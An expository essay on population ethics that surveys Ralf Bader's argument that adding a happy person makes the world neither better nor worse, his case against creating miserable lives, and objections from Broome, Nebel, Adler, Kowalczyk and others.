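# Ralf Bader's Defence of Neutrality about Creating People

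## The dispute over whether adding a happy person makes the world better

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people ever live and who they are. In one of its simplest cases, a couple could have a child who would be happy, the parents would be equally well off either way, and nobody else would gain or lose. Many people think the child's happiness is not a reason to have it. Ralf Bader, a philosopher at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, defends this view in *The asymmetry* (2022). He argues that a person's well-being is good only on condition that the person exists. If that is right, a world with the extra happy person is neither better nor worse than the world without. Total utilitarians think the child's happy life would make the world better.

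### The neutrality intuition and the asymmetry

The neutrality intuition is that adding a person, apart from effects on others, makes the world neither better nor worse. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." John Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, considers this our most common intuition about adding people and shares it, but ultimately rejects it. The population here is timeless, meaning that it includes everyone who lives at any point in history. A person is therefore absent from it only if they never exist, and killing someone does not remove them.

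Broome argues that scarce resources cannot explain why we favour prolonging lives but not creating them. Each newcomer leaves less for everybody else, but people who already exist use up resources too, and societies go to great lengths to keep them alive. The neutrality intuition has large practical effects. When a government makes roads safer, the people it saves go on to have children and further descendants, whose combined well-being will usually far exceed that of the people saved. Economists who put a value on road safety leave these descendants out, and so omit the largest part of that value if the neutrality intuition is false.

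The neutrality intuition, as Broome and Bader understand it, concerns which worlds are better, whereas the asymmetry concerns what people have reason to do. According to the asymmetry, the fact that a life would be worth living ("happy", in Bader's shorthand) does not by itself give anyone a reason to create it, but the fact that a life would be worth not living ("miserable") does by itself give a reason not to create it.

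The words "by itself" set aside effects on other people. The asymmetry allows that a couple may have reasons to have a child, such as wanting a companion for an older child or someone to take over the farm. It denies only that the new child's own happiness is a reason. This is a stronger claim than that the couple may stay childless, since they could be free to put their own plans first even if the child's happiness gave them some reason to create it. Bader points out that the asymmetry rules out even a weak reason of this kind that other considerations could outweigh.

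### The total view, Heyd's view and the asymmetry

The total view ranks outcomes by how much well-being they contain. Philosophers describe an outcome by its distribution, a list of everyone who ever lives in it with each person's lifetime well-being. In *Person-affecting utilitarianism* (2022), Bader writes the total view as V(D) = Σ V(x), meaning that the value of a distribution D is the sum of the values for each person x in it. Lives above zero are worth living. If three people have lives at levels 4, 4 and 6, the total is 14, and adding a fourth person at level 5 raises it to 19. On this view, the couple's happy child makes the world better in the same way.

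In *Population axiology*, a survey of theories about which populations are better, Hilary Greaves explains the reasoning behind this view: lives worth living are good things, and more of a good thing is generally better. She adds that if the child would improve the world, the couple presumably have some moral reason to have it, but other reasons may easily override that one, so it doesn't follow that they are obliged to have children. Many people reject even this weaker claim. Another well-known objection to the total view is that it implies the "repugnant conclusion" that, for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population in which every life is barely worth living would be better.

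David Heyd holds a radical person-affecting view. Person-affecting theories tie the goodness of outcomes to how they affect particular people. According to Greaves's summary in *Week 3*, her notes for a 2015 Oxford class, Heyd holds that one outcome can be better than another only if exactly the same people exist in both. On his view, choices about which people will exist lie outside ethics, so there is no reason for or against the couple having their child, even if the child would suffer all its life.

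Heyd's view is hard to accept even when the number of people is fixed. Greaves's survey describes a case in which one of two populations will exist, equal in size but with no members in common. Everyone in one would live in bliss, and everyone in the other would live in hell. Heyd cannot say that the blissful future is better, but Bader can, because he allows comparisons between populations of equal size whoever their members are. Heyd had argued against this half-way position. He held that comparing the welfare of two different potential people is logically no different from comparing a potential person's existence with non-existence, and so requires an impersonal standpoint. Bader replies that Heyd confuses the impersonal with the impartial. Ranking a life at level 9 above a different person's life at level 5 requires only impartiality, the view that it makes no difference who lives which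 life. It does not require claiming that either life is better than nobody living at all.

Defenders of the asymmetry want reasons against creating miserable lives without reasons for creating happy ones. Bader sets the three positions side by side in a table, which comes to this in words:

| | Total view and other impersonal theories | Heyd's person-affecting view | The asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
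| Happy life | Reason to add it | No reason to add it | No reason to add it |
| Miserable life | Reason not to add it | No reason not to add it | Reason not to add it |

If the asymmetry is correct, the total view is wrong about happy lives and Heyd's view is wrong about miserable ones. Both views go wrong because they treat the two kinds of life alike. If a life can be better or worse than no life in some respect that matters, then misery counts against creating someone and happiness counts in favour, whereas if no such comparison is possible, neither counts.

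Bader thinks the asymmetry, on which we have reason not to create miserable people but no reason to create happy ones, is easier to explain from a person-affecting view than from total utilitarianism. A total utilitarian would have to explain why the value of a happy life provides no reason when the disvalue of a miserable life does, which is hard to square with ordinary principles connecting values and reasons. A person-affecting theorist only has to find a reason against creating miserable people, and reasons can have sources other than the value of outcomes. This argument supports starting from a person-affecting view if one accepts the asymmetry, but it has no force against a total utilitarian who is willing to give the asymmetry up.

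### Why neutral cannot mean equally good

Anyone who accepts the neutrality intuition still has to say how the world with the extra person compares with the world without them. Broome gave a short argument showing that the two cannot be equally good, although that is the obvious answer.

Let A be any population. Let A1 be A with one person added at wellbeing level 5, and let A2 be A with the same person added at level 6. Nobody else is affected in either case. Suppose that adding a person leaves the world equally good. Then A1 and A2 are each exactly as good as A, and because equal goodness is transitive, they are exactly as good as each other. But A1 and A2 contain the same people, and A2 is better for one of them and worse for none, so A2 is better than A1. The assumption therefore leads to a contradiction.

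The argument works however small the gap between the levels is, for example with levels of 5 and 5.01. It needs only transitivity and the principle that, among outcomes with the same people in them, one that is better for someone and worse for nobody is better, so it does not depend on utilitarianism. Greaves lists ways of resisting the argument, including denying that equal goodness is transitive, which she marks "hopeless?".

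Broome concludes that at most one level of well-being can be neutral, so that adding a life at that level leaves the world exactly as good as before. As Wlodek Rabinowicz (2009) presents Broome's theory in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, each person contributes their well-being minus the neutral level, and it is vague where exactly that level lies. The couple's child would therefore make the world better or worse unless its life fell precisely at that level. Broome suggests that part of the intuition may survive as a claim about responsibility, though not as a claim about goodness. Perhaps the couple could improve the world by having a child and yet do nothing wrong by declining.

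To keep neutrality as a claim about goodness, one has to say that neither of the two worlds is better than the other and that they are not equally good. Broome illustrates this relation with Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between looking after his mother in France and joining the Free French Forces in Britain. Plausibly, neither choice was better, but they were not equally good, because a small improvement to one would not have made it better than the other. The argument about A1 and A2 fails on this reading, since "neither better nor worse than" is not transitive. A can be neither better nor worse than either A1 or A2, even though A2 is better than A1.

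### Limited and unlimited neutrality

Most philosophers who take this approach restrict it to a neutral range, a band of well-being levels within which an added life makes the world neither better nor worse. Adding a life above the band makes the world better, and adding one below it makes the world worse. Jacob Nebel (2015) gives a precise version in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*. For each level in the band, he subtracts that level from each person's well-being and adds up the results. One outcome is at least as good as another only if its sum is at least as great for every level in the band.

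Suppose the band runs from 0 to 10. A person added at level 5 contributes +5 if one subtracts 0 and −5 if one subtracts 10. Neither world is better, because the sign depends on which level one subtracts. A person added at 12 contributes at least +2 whichever level one picks, so the addition makes the world better. A person added at −3 always contributes a negative amount, so the addition makes it worse.

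Philosophers disagree about where the band should begin and end. Rabinowicz puts the lower end at zero or above, because a life that is worse than non-existence for the person living it would arguably make the world worse. The upper end can be as high as one likes. Steele observes in *Neutrality and longtermism* that a range from zero to infinity captures both the neutrality of happy lives and the asymmetry. On that range, adding a happy life never makes the world better, however good the life is, but adding a miserable life always makes it worse.

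Bader's neutrality applies to every possible life, so on his view even adding a person at −3 makes the world neither better nor worse. Nebel describes this as a neutral band with no upper or lower bound. The lack of bounds also affects whether the worlds with and without the added person are comparable. Nebel starts with one person at level 100 and considers adding a second at either 100 or 1. If the neutral band runs from 0 to 5, adding the second person at 100 is an improvement, and having both people at 100 is plainly better than having one of them at 1. The original outcome and the one with the second person at 1 are therefore both worse than the outcome with both at 100. Nebel assumes that things comparable with the same thing are comparable with each other, and concludes that these two outcomes are comparable, if only roughly, as the genius of Einstein might be compared with that of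 Bach.

On Bader's theory, any two outcomes with the same number of people are comparable, while outcomes with different numbers are "non-comparable", meaning that the relation of being better does not apply to them at all. He bases this on conditional goodness, the idea that a life's goodness presupposes that someone exists to live it.

Unlimited neutrality has one clear advantage over a limited range. Broome objected to the range that it is ad hoc. Sartre's student faced a clash between different values, love and patriotism, and the clash explains why neither option was better. Adding a moderately happy person involves no clash, only more of the same value. Rabinowicz answers with a general theory of value on which two things can be "on a par" if it is permissible to prefer either of them. Nebel sides with Broome here, because parity seems to require that each option be better in some way,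 and a good extra life seems to make nothing worse. He thinks Bader escapes the objection, since total non-comparability needs no such clash. (Broome's other complaint, that this kind of neutrality is "greedy" and swallows up real gains and losses, applies to both views.)

In exchange, Bader gives up an explanation of the reason against creating miserable lives that Steele's range already provides. If such lives fall below the neutral range, they make the world worse. Bader must find the reason somewhere other than in the value of outcomes.

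### Bader's texts

Bader's theory circulated long before he published it. The reading list for Greaves's 2015 class includes a 79-page manuscript, "Neutrality and conditional goodness", and a 29-page version of "The asymmetry". Nebel's thesis of the same year devotes most of a chapter to Bader's view and its alternatives. The long manuscript remains unpublished, and some parts of the theory, including Bader's rules for choosing between populations of different sizes, are known only from what Greaves and Nebel report. Bader's publication list gives two papers on the subject from 2022: "The asymmetry", in a volume on the legacy of Derek Parfit, and "Person-affecting utilitarianism", in the *Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics*. Both refer readers to further manuscripts for the full case. According to his University of Fribourg page, his book *Person-Affecting Population Ethics* is under contract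 with Oxford University Press. In September 2026 Bader also began a four-year project on non-identity problems, funded by the Swiss National Science Foundation. These problems arise when people would not have existed without the act that seems to harm them, as when climate policy affects which people will be born.

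## Bader's case that existence cannot be compared with non-existence

Bader derives neutrality from conditional goodness. A person's happiness is good, and others have reason to promote it, only if the person exists, and this condition has nothing to do with time. A couple who will have a certain child whatever they do already have reason to make that child's life go well. But if one of their options is never to have the child, they cannot use its happiness to judge whether that option is better or worse than the others.

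The argument has four premises:

1. "Better for x" is a relation between two lives of x. If x never exists in one of two outcomes, there is only one life and nothing to compare it with.
2. A life is good or bad because of its features, such as how happy it is. A life that nobody lives has no features, so its value is undefined.
3. General good, the goodness of a distribution, consists in nothing beyond the personal good of its members.
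4. There is no impersonal good, which would make the world better whether or not it was better for anyone.

If all four premises are true, existence is not better than, worse than, or equally as good as non-existence from any point of view. Premises 1 and 2 are separate arguments against comparativism, the view that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing. Premise 3 extends the result from single people to whole distributions, and premise 4 rules out ranking existence against non-existence by impersonal good.

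An undefined value is different from a value of zero. A student who gets every exam question wrong scores zero and ranks last in the class, but one who never sat the exam has no rank. If never existing had a value of zero, a life at level 5 would be better than never existing and a life at −3 would be worse.

### The container objection

Premises 1 and 2 allow that a happy child might make the world better even if existence is not better for the child. Bader argues against this possibility by developing an old complaint that utilitarians treat people as containers of utility. He quotes Jonathan Bennett's remark that some philosophers deplore "the situation where some happiness lacks a person" as well as the situation where a person lacks happiness.

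The complaint is easiest to make against utilitarians who follow G. E. Moore and do not use the idea of something being good *for* a person. They want there to be happiness because it makes the world better, and they cannot want it for anyone's sake. If happiness could exist without anyone having it, they would have the same reason to want it.

Other utilitarians accept that happiness is good for the person who has it. They then need a function f that converts personal good into impersonal good, V_impersonal(x) = f(V_personal(x)), and they add up the results. Bader says that personal good is ethically relevant on such a theory, because it determines how much impersonal good there is, but not ethically significant, because it does not matter in its own right. He compares this to someone who sees that a painting is beautiful but values it only because beautiful paintings are expensive.

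Average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average well-being, shows how far the two kinds of good can diverge. In a world of two people at −10, adding a third at −4 counts as an improvement because it raises the average to −8, although the third person is miserable and nobody else gains. Theories that subtract a fixed amount for each person avoid the repugnant conclusion, but Bader thinks they are open to the same complaint. Derek Parfit compared a vast population of barely worthwhile lives to a heap of milk bottles holding a drop each. On Bader's reading, these theories still rank outcomes only by the quantity of milk and merely add the assumption that the bottles leak.

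A utilitarian could answer that happiness makes the world better *because* it is good for the person. Bader replies that adding a happy person would make the world impersonally better without being better for anyone, so impersonal good cannot always rest on personal good. This reply assumes that existing is not better for the happy person, which comparativists dispute. The container objection therefore depends partly on premises 1 and 2. Greaves notes that total utilitarians are also likely to answer that they need not have reached their view by thinking of people as containers.

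A theory could also let both personal and impersonal good matter in their own right. Bader objects that this counts the same happiness twice. Suppose one person is at level 5, and we can either raise them to 10 or create a second person at 5. Each option adds 5 units of impersonal good, but only the first also adds 5 units of personal good, so the theory is biased towards people who exist anyway, though many people would welcome that bias.

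Bader's other objection is that personal and impersonal good have no common unit and cannot be added. One could then call one outcome better than another only if it was at least as good in both respects and better in one. Populations of different sizes never meet this condition, because they are non-comparable in personal good. Bader's own theory does not rank them either, so this failure to rank them is no reason to prefer his theory. But it does mean that appealing to impersonal good would not help in the cases where its defenders most want to use it.

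Premise 3 faces a difficulty when a gain to one person outweighs a loss to another, because neither person's point of view includes both. Dennis McKerlie concluded that anyone who weighs the two must adopt an impersonal point of view. Bader answers that adding up the good and bad years of a single life does not introduce a new kind of good, and that adding across people need not do so either. On his view, calling a distribution better is a claim about how things go for the people in it, taken together.

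### Same-number utilitarianism

Having rejected both comparativism and impersonal good, Bader arrives at same-number utilitarianism. Where |D| is the number of people in D and V(x) is the personal good of x's life:

D ≥ D′ if and only if |D| = |D′| and the sum of V(x) over D ≥ the sum of V(x) over D′

Suppose a couple is deciding when to conceive, and the woman has a temporary illness. If they conceive now, they will have Ann, who will live at wellbeing level 4. If they wait two months, they will have a different child, Ben, who will live at level 7. The parents are at level 6 either way. Conceiving now gives (6, 6, 4), a total of 16, and waiting gives (6, 6, 7), a total of 19. Both distributions have three members, so their totals can be compared, and waiting is better because its total is higher.

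This is a case of the non-identity problem. Conceiving now seems worse, but it is hard to say for whom, because Ann would not otherwise exist and Ben never will. Many philosophers define a person-affecting view by the rule that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. Anyone who accepts this rule and rejects comparativism cannot say that waiting is better. Bader rejects the rule because he thinks it wrongly excludes impartiality and fails to exclude impersonal theories.

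His own solution relies on the impartiality he defends against Heyd. Living at level 7 would be better for Ann than living at level 4, so (6, 6, 7) with Ann is better than (6, 6, 4) with Ann. Replacing Ann with Ben at the same level makes the outcome neither better nor worse, so (6, 6, 7) with Ben is also better than (6, 6, 4) with Ann.

In *Narrowly person-affecting axiology*, Adler (2024) doubts that anyone who rejects comparativism can reach this result. He studies theories that rank outcomes only by people's gains and losses. If existence cannot be compared with non-existence, neither Ann nor Ben has a gain or loss to weigh. Adler acknowledges that Bader disagrees.

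Bader can reply that, unlike in a comparison with non-existence, each outcome here contains a life, and both lives have features that make them good or bad. But no fact about what is better *for Ann* or *for Ben* determines how her life at 4 compares with his at 7. Reducing general good to personal good doesn't determine this either, so impartiality is a substantial further assumption.

The ordering also avoids Broome's contradiction. Adding a fourth person to (4, 4, 6) at level 6 is better than adding them at level 5, because the total is 20 rather than 19, but neither result is comparable with the original three-person distribution.

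### Comparativist replies

Broome gave the best-known argument against comparativism. If it were better for Ann to live than never to live, it would have been worse for her if she had never lived. But if she had never lived, there would have been no Ann for it to be worse for.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The value of existence*, deny that the first step follows. They treat "better for" as a relation between a person and two states of affairs. States of affairs are abstract and exist even if they never come about, but a person exists only if she lives. If Ann lives, all three exist, and her life can be better for her than non-existence, which is then worse for her. It does not follow that non-existence *would have been* worse for her if she had never existed, because the relation would then have lacked a person.

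Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015), in *On the social and personal value of existence*, think this makes the value of existence depend oddly on what people decide. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz had earlier appealed to a guardian angel who acts only for a possible child's sake. If the child's life would be awful, the angel would prefer that the child never exist, so never existing is better for the child. But once the parents irrevocably decide against having the child, there will never be a child for whom this is true, so never existing is no longer better for the child.

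Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve hold instead that never existing can be worse for someone who never exists. We can describe a son Admiral Nelson might have had if he had survived Trafalgar, and say that this son would have had a wonderful life. They think this is enough to make it true that never being born is worse for the son. They agree that the son has no level of well-being in the world where he is never born. They claim only that some level of well-being is equivalent to never existing, and that any life above that level is better.

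These replies answer Broome more directly than they answer Bader, whose relation must hold between two lives. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find a person and two states of affairs in the world where Ann lives, but Ann still has only one life there. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve can describe the life that Nelson's son would have had, but the world without him contains no second life of his. Greaves suggests that a metaphysics on which merely possible people exist might help the comparativist, but it would supply the missing person without supplying the missing life.

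The dispute is therefore about whether "better for" relates lives or states of affairs. Everyday comparisons cannot settle this, because the two readings give the same verdict when a person exists in both outcomes. Comparativists can point to the thought that each of us is lucky to have been born. Greaves treats the guardian angel's apparent preferences as strong evidence for comparativism, although she wonders whether *defining* "better for" by those preferences gets things backwards. In his published papers, Bader defends the two-term reading in only a few sentences and refers to an unpublished manuscript, "The neutrality of existence".

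Premise 2 raises a separate problem for comparativists, who must explain what gives non-existence its place in the ranking. Adler, who finds comparativism plausible, gives non-existence the level of a life that is exactly as good for a person as never existing. This fixes where non-existence ranks if the comparison makes sense, but it does not explain why any life should be equally good. The natural explanation is that non-existence contains neither happiness nor misery. But on Bader's view, non-existence involves no life that could lack happiness or misery.

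Bader points out that a similar question arises for impersonal theories. If a life with no moments is not a life, then perhaps a distribution with no people is not a distribution, and total utilitarians may be unable to rank a world where no one ever lives.

### Good for someone without being better

Some philosophers accept that existence is never better for a person than non-existence but say that it can still be *good* for them. Parfit and Jeff McMahan have defended versions of this idea, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve attribute another to Krister Bykvist. If this idea is right, Bader's first two premises could be true and the couple might still have a reason to create a happy child, because they would be giving the child something good without making it better off.

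Bader accepts that a happy life is good for the person who lives it, but denies that this favours creating the person. In his view, goodness favours one option over another only by providing more reason for it than there is for the alternative. That requires both options to have a defined amount of goodness, and never existing has no defined amount. Greaves, who is also sceptical, doubts that "good" has a clear sense here unless it means "better than some implicit baseline", and suspects that a purely non-comparative sense would be morally irrelevant.

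Bader's reply depends on a theory of reasons that his opponents can reject. They could hold that the goodness of a life is in itself a reason to create it, without any comparison with non-existence. Showing that existence and non-existence cannot be compared would not refute that view.

### What follows if comparativism is true

Comparativism would make neutrality false even if Bader is right that only personal good matters. As Adler explains, if a happy life is better for a person than non-existence, then creating that person benefits them. An outcome that is better for someone and worse for no one is better overall, so the couple would make the world better by having a happy child.

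The repugnant conclusion follows as well, provided that numbers can measure well-being. A small case based on Adler's proof starts with two people at level 10:

1. Add eight people at level 0. This is equally good, since a life at 0 is exactly as good for each of them as not existing.
2. Share the well-being out equally, so that all ten people are at 2. This is better, on the assumption that transfers from better-off to worse-off people are improvements.
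3. Raise everyone to 3. This is better for all ten.
4. Replace the ten people with ten different people at the same level. This is equally good, because identities do not matter.

Ten people at 3 are therefore better than two people at 10. With enough people, the same steps work for any level above zero.

Adler accepts this as a drawback of his view. Bader thinks comparativism makes the conclusion less repugnant, because the additional people gain more than the original people lose, and nobody sacrifices personal good for the sake of an impersonal total. But a comparativist total view is incompatible with the neutrality intuition, so Bader's case for neutrality depends on premises 1 and 2, however strong the container objection is.

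Even if Bader can compare different people in populations of equal size, Adler thinks the widespread non-comparability between populations of different sizes is reason enough to reject the theory. It means that adding many people with terrible lives does not make the world worse. Adler's objection is strongest in this case, because anyone who shares the neutrality intuition already accepts that adding people with wonderful lives does not make the world better.

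### The dominance argument against incomplete orderings

In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use risky choices to argue against incomparability in general. They rely mainly on two principles. Under Negative Dominance, one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is at least as good as some possible outcome of the second. Under Personal Good, if everyone has the same chance of existing in both lotteries, one lottery is better if it gives someone better prospects and everyone else prospects that are at least as good.

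Their argument applies to Bader's ordering. Suppose that Cleo exists at level 5 whatever happens, and that a coin toss determines whether Ann and Ben exist:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Ann at 5, no Ben | Ben at 5, no Ann |
| Lottery 2 | Ann at 6, Ben at 5 | Neither exists |

Ann and Ben each have a one-half chance of existing under either lottery. Lottery 2 gives Ann a chance of a life at 6 instead of 5, and Ben's prospects are the same, so Personal Good implies that Lottery 2 is better. But Lottery 1 always produces two people, counting Cleo, while Lottery 2 produces three or one. On Bader's ordering, no outcome of one lottery is comparable with any outcome of the other, so Negative Dominance implies that Lottery 2 is not better. Bader has to give up one of the two principles.

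Tarsney and colleagues think defenders of incomparability would most naturally give up Negative Dominance. They offer a weaker replacement, based on every admissible way of filling the gaps in an incomplete ranking. This suits philosophers who think incomparability arises because several complete rankings are equally acceptable, but it is of little use to Bader, who thinks no complete ranking is acceptable.

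According to Tarsney and colleagues, Bader discovered the puzzle independently and said in conversation that he would give up Personal Good. This is an awkward choice for a person-affecting theorist, because the principle concerns each lottery from each person's point of view and involves no claim about the value of non-existence.

It has some points in its favour, however. People benefit only from how their lives go, not from how they might have gone, so a theory based on personal good could reasonably apply to outcomes and not to prospects. Bader could still hold that if the same people exist in two outcomes, and one outcome is better for some of them and worse for none, then that outcome is better. Bader also denies that we can calculate expected values across populations of different sizes, which fits with rejecting Personal Good in this case.

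The two principles also conflict for total utilitarians when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Tarsney and colleagues describe two lotteries of this kind, one of which gives every possible person better prospects but is certain to produce a lower total. Even someone with a complete ordering may therefore have to restrict one of the principles, so Bader's rejection of Personal Good is a weaker objection to his view than it first appears.

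## Bader's case against creating miserable lives

If no life is better or worse than non-existence, nothing in Bader's ranking of outcomes counts against having a child who would suffer all its life. Bader accepts this and bases his case against having the child on a requirement of consistency. Once a miserable life exists, it would be better for it to end sooner, which is a reason to shorten it. He argues that anyone who acted on every reason of this kind could not create the life.

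Bader does not appeal to a right against being created, because nobody holds such a right before they exist, and once they exist, it is too late to prevent their creation. He also wants a reason that he can weigh against benefits to other people, which is hard to do with rights.

### What makes a life miserable

It is natural to call a life worth not living if it is worse than never existing. Bader cannot use this definition, so he compares a life with shorter versions of itself. A "shortening" is the same life cut off at an earlier time. Take a life that loses 2 units of well-being every year:

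| Length of life | 8 years | 4 years | 2 years | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime well-being | −16 | −8 | −4 | −2 |

However short this life is, an even shorter version would be better. If V(L, t) is the value of life L up to time t, the life meets this condition:

For every t in L, there is an earlier t′ such that V(L, t′) > V(L, t)

Bader defines a miserable life as one that is exactly as good as some life that meets the condition. A life that includes happy periods but comes to −16 overall is also miserable, because it is exactly as good as the eight-year life in the table. A neutral life is at the lowest level that no miserable life exceeds, and a happy life is better than a neutral one.

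The definition requires everything good or bad in a life to shrink towards nothing as the life gets shorter. Suppose instead that having lived at all, however briefly, were worth 5 units. A person who lost 2 units a year and died after one year would have a life worth +3, but any shorter version of that life would be better, so the definition would count it as miserable. Bader therefore rules out goods whose value does not depend on how long a life lasts.

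### The shortening consistency constraint

Suppose a couple, each at level 6, could have a child with the life in the table. Depending on when the child's life ends, the outcome is (6, 6, −16), (6, 6, −8), (6, 6, −4) or (6, 6, −2), with totals of −4, 4, 8 and 10. These outcomes are comparable because each contains three people, and they improve as the child's life gets shorter. If we keep halving the life, its length approaches zero, and the limit of the series is (6, 6), in which the child never exists. The child's well-being also approaches zero, but the limit is not a life at level zero, and (6, 6) is not better than any outcome in the series.

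Bader then imagines an ideal agent who can end the life at any moment and always does so when that would make things better. The child could not be alive after one year, because the agent would already have ended the life at six months. Nor could it be alive at six months, because the agent would have ended the life at three months. The same reasoning applies to every moment, so the agent's commitment is logically incompatible with the child ever existing.

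The shortening consistency constraint turns this into a rule. An action violates it if there is an alternative that meets two conditions:

- We can shorten the effects of choosing the action over the alternative step by step, with their not occurring at all as the limit.
- For every shortening in the series, there is an even shorter one that is better.

Bader's constraint is that we should not start something if we would have reason to prevent all of its effects. Creating a miserable child violates this constraint even though it does not make the outcome worse.

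A happy life does not violate the constraint. If the child gained 2 units a year, its life would be worth 16 after eight years and 8 after four, so the ideal agent would let it continue. The agent therefore has a reason not to cut the life short, but this is not a reason to begin it. Satisfying the constraint makes an action permissible without giving anyone a reason to perform it.

The argument does not seem to carry over to making happy lives longer. If a longer happy life is always better, there may be no best length, but an agent who keeps extending the life still ends up with a life, perhaps an infinitely long one, whereas an agent who keeps shortening a miserable life ends up with none.

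### Could the same reasoning show that happy lives improve the world?

Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, a thesis that Bader co-supervised, applies similar reasoning to the value of outcomes. Suppose someone has a happy life of 80 years, and we repeatedly halve its length. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and the series approaches the person never existing. Kowalczyk proposes that if outcomes get steadily worse along a series, the limit must be worse than the starting point. It follows that the world with the happy person is better than the world without them, which contradicts neutrality.

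Bader has to reject this principle. He can accept a weaker one that Kowalczyk also discusses, that the limit of a worsening series is not *better* than its starting point, because non-comparable outcomes satisfy it. But he needs the limit to matter for what we should do without showing how good non-existence is. His argument meets this need because it rules out the life by appeal to the ideal agent's commitments and never assigns a value to the limit. Someone who finds Kowalczyk's stronger principle as plausible as Bader's constraint will still conclude that miserable lives make the world worse and happy lives make it better.

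### Lives with no first moment

The ideal agent can prevent the life entirely only if the life has no first moment. Otherwise, she could stop it at any later moment, but it would still have existed at the first. Bader suggests that time may have no smallest parts, or that a life must last for some time but has no shortest possible length. His argument also requires that there be no smallest unit of value. If there were one, the series would end with a shortest life that mattered.

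Kowalczyk shows that the argument can still work if biology sets a minimum length for a life. Suppose a life must last *more than* one day. We can then shorten a life from 30,000 days to 15,000.5, then to 7,500.75, and so on towards exactly one day. That is too short to be a life, so the limit is again no life at all. But if a life must last *at least* one day, the limit is a one-day life, and the argument does not rule out creating it.

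Kowalczyk thinks discrete time is not a pressing worry, because physics usually treats time as continuous. But it is odd that the reason against creating eighty years of agony would depend on whether time is continuous. Few people who accept the asymmetry would give it up if they learned that pain has a shortest possible duration.

### Lives that start well

Many miserable lives begin well. Suppose someone gains 2 units a year for ten years and then loses 2 units a year for twenty. Their total welfare peaks at +20 and ends at −20. The ideal agent would end this life after ten years, but she would have no reason to prevent those ten years, so creating this person does not violate the constraint.

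Bader offers two ways to deal with such lives. One is to weaken the constraint by comparing each shortened life only with the complete life. Ending this life after one year would leave it at +2, and ending it after 25 years at −10, both better than the complete life's −20. At every point there is therefore more reason to end the life than to let it run its full length, so the weaker constraint forbids creating it.

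This treats the agent as if, at each point, she could only stop the life immediately or never stop it. Bader acknowledges that one agent could not face all these choices one after another. The change also weakens the original motivation for the constraint, since an agent with full control would want the first ten years to happen.

The other way is to narrow the asymmetry, so that there is reason not to extend a life beyond its peak but no reason not to start it. A couple who could not end the life after ten years would then have no reason not to create it. Even a single good morning at the start of a terrible life would remove the reason not to create that life. To defend the asymmetry as most people understand it, Bader needs the weaker constraint.

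### Why should an impossible commitment bind anyone?

No parent can make infinitely many decisions about when a life should end. Bader replies that the ideal agent only illustrates what there is reason to do. The reasons to shorten the life come from how bad it is, and they remain even if nobody can act on them. Nebel finds this explanation compelling and takes the underlying idea to be that we have reason not to do what we would then have reason to undo.

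But infinitely many sensible decisions can add up to a foolish plan. Kowalczyk discusses a puzzle by Pollock in which an immortal wine lover owns a bottle that improves every day. Each day they have reason to wait, but if they always wait, they never drink the wine, and nobody concludes that they should never drink it. Bader can point out that never drinking the wine is worse than drinking it on any given day, whereas never creating the miserable person is not worse than creating them, so there is no reason to stop short of the limit.

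Kowalczyk also gives an argument with only two decisions. Suppose it is permissible to create someone whose life gets steadily worse. An agent can choose to create nobody, or create this person with a life of 80 years, 40 years, 20 years, and so on. She then gets one chance to change her choice for a small fee. If she chose a life, it is worth paying to halve it. If she chose to create nobody, she may pay to create the 80-year life, since we are supposing that is permissible. Whatever she chose, she may end up paying for something she could have had for free.

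Permission not to create happy people does not lead to this problem. This difference gives Bader's asymmetry some independent support, although the agent could avoid the problem by making a plan and keeping to it.

### Effects on others and mixed groups

Thornley notes that the asymmetry does not determine what we should do when creating someone would affect existing people, or when we could create several people. Bader's constraint applies to these cases if we shorten all the effects of an action together.

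Suppose a child would live at −4 but other people would gain 6. The effects would total +2, and halving them would leave only +1. Because shortening them would make things worse, creating the child is permissible. If the others gained only 3, the effects would total −1 and shortening them would be an improvement, so there would be reason not to create the child. The reason against creating miserable people is therefore not absolute.

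Bader treats groups in the same way. There is reason not to create a pair of twins if one would have a well-being of −8 and the other 3, but not if the second would have 10. Bader needs to shorten both lives together, because otherwise a single miserable person would count decisively against creating any group, however happy its other members. When it is uncertain how a life will go, he applies the same test to expected well-being.

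Bader holds that benefits to others can cancel a reason against creating someone but never produce a moral reason in favour, because they give reasons only from the point of view of the people who receive them. Suppose a couple could have a happy child whose umbilical cord blood would save its older sister. The sister has a reason to want the child to exist, but Bader's account implies that there is no reason to create the child from the moral point of view, which takes everyone into account. This is hard to believe, since the new child would be happy and the sister would otherwise die.

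### Broome's greediness objection

Broome complains that this sort of neutrality is greedy, because adding a supposedly neutral person can cancel out a real harm to somebody else. Greaves reports his example in the notes for her 2015 Oxford class. An existing person is at level 6, and everyone else is unaffected. We could do one of three things:

- **Add nobody**, leaving the existing person at 6.
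- **Add a person at 1**, leaving the existing person at 6.
- **Add a person at 4**, which lowers the existing person to 4.

The third option is better than the second, because both contain the same number of people and the third has a total of 8 while the second has 7. If adding nobody were better than the third option, it would therefore also be better than the second, which contradicts neutrality. So the harm to the existing person cannot make the third option worse than adding nobody, although it seems to, since the added person's existence is supposed to be neutral.

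On Bader's view the outcomes are non-comparable anyway, so he might hope that his constraint would forbid the harm. Suppose that adding someone lowers the existing person from 6 to 4, and that all the effects shrink in proportion. The totals for the two people are then:

| Share of the effects that occur | All | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added person at 4 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 5.5 + 1 = 6.5 |
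| Added person at 1 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 5 + 0.5 = 5.5 | 5.5 + 0.25 = 5.75 |

If the added person's happiness would be at 4, shortening the effects makes things worse, so the constraint permits adding them. If it would be at 1, shortening the effects makes things better, so there is reason not to add them. The harm to the existing person is the same in both cases, and only the added person's happiness differs. In the first case, that happiness offsets the harm, even though the added person's existence is supposed to be neutral.

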